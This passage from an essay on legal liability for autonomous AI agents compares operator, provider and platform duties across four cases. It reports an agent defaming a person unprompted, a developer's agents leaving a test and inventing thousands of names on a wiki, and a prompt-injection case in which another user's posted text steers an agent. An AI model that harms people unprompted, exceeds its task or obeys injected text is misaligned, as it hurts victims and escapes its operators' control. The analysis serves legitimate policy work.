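The stronger party can also use a contract to move responsibility onto people with little control. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of its site, according to Cooley. The Ninth Circuit noted that its decision doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its user terms. A shopper could therefore face consequences because Perplexity chose not to identify its agent. Goldman warns that people could unknowingly take on significant legal risk if they don't check the terms of every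 service they visit.

Lawmakers can limit this by letting companies agree by contract which of them ultimately pays, but not letting those contracts reduce the victim's rights. The victim could claim the full loss from any legally responsible company, which could then recover the others' shares under their contract.

### Applying the rules to four cases

| Case | Operator liability | Provider duties | Platform duties | Contract | Most important missing fact |
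|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent defames someone unprompted | The operator pays | Preserve the agent's prompts | Help find the operator | May blame the operator but doesn't bind the victim | Who the operator is |
| A developer's agents leave a test | The developer pays | The developer reports itself | May burden the victim | Usually none with the victim | When the developer knew |
| Injected text hijacks an agent | The operator pays unless a defence applies | Preserve the injected text | Help find who posted it | May blame the operator | Who wrote the text |
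| One person runs hundreds of accounts | That person pays once someone links the accounts | Compare billing records | Verify people and limit accounts | Allows the platform to ban the accounts | Whether one person controls them |

Holding operators strictly liable for defamation would probably require new legislation in the United States, where defamation law generally requires at least negligence. MJ Rathbun's operator might still be liable under that standard, because his habit of telling the agent not to consult him is evidence of careless supervision, even if he never ordered the attack. Whether he ordered it would affect any punishment and whether the model needed repair. Before any of this could be decided, Shambaugh would need the operator's name.

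When a developer's agents leave a test, the developer is both operator and provider, so a logging duty leaves the evidence with the company that has the most to lose from it. Duties on platforms are worse, because the platform can be the victim. Under such a duty, the German wiki's volunteer moderator would have had to verify more than 3,000 names that OpenAI's agents had made up. The missing date of discovery matters because a company that lets its agents continue after discovering what they are doing is much more blameworthy than one that stops them the same day.

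The rules differ most when an agent is hijacked. Under both strict operator liability and Moltbook's terms, Ana, the owner from the earlier examples, would be responsible, although Ben wrote the text that steered her agent. Provider duties would preserve that text but wouldn't compensate anyone, while a platform that had verified its users might identify Ben. If nobody finds him, an innocent person has to bear the loss. Ana chose the agent's permissions, which is a reason for her to bear it rather than the victim. That reason is weaker if the platform told agents to read strangers' posts every 30 minutes and did little to remove malicious ones. In that case, the platform should pay a share.

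When one person runs hundreds of accounts, strict operator liability achieves little until somebody shows that the same person is behind them. The platform can act earlier by limiting registrations, and a model provider can check whether one customer paid for all the agents. Both could still miss someone who used stolen API keys or ran an open model at home. Lawmakers could require identification for every account, but honest users would lose their anonymity, and a determined operator could still buy verified accounts from other people.
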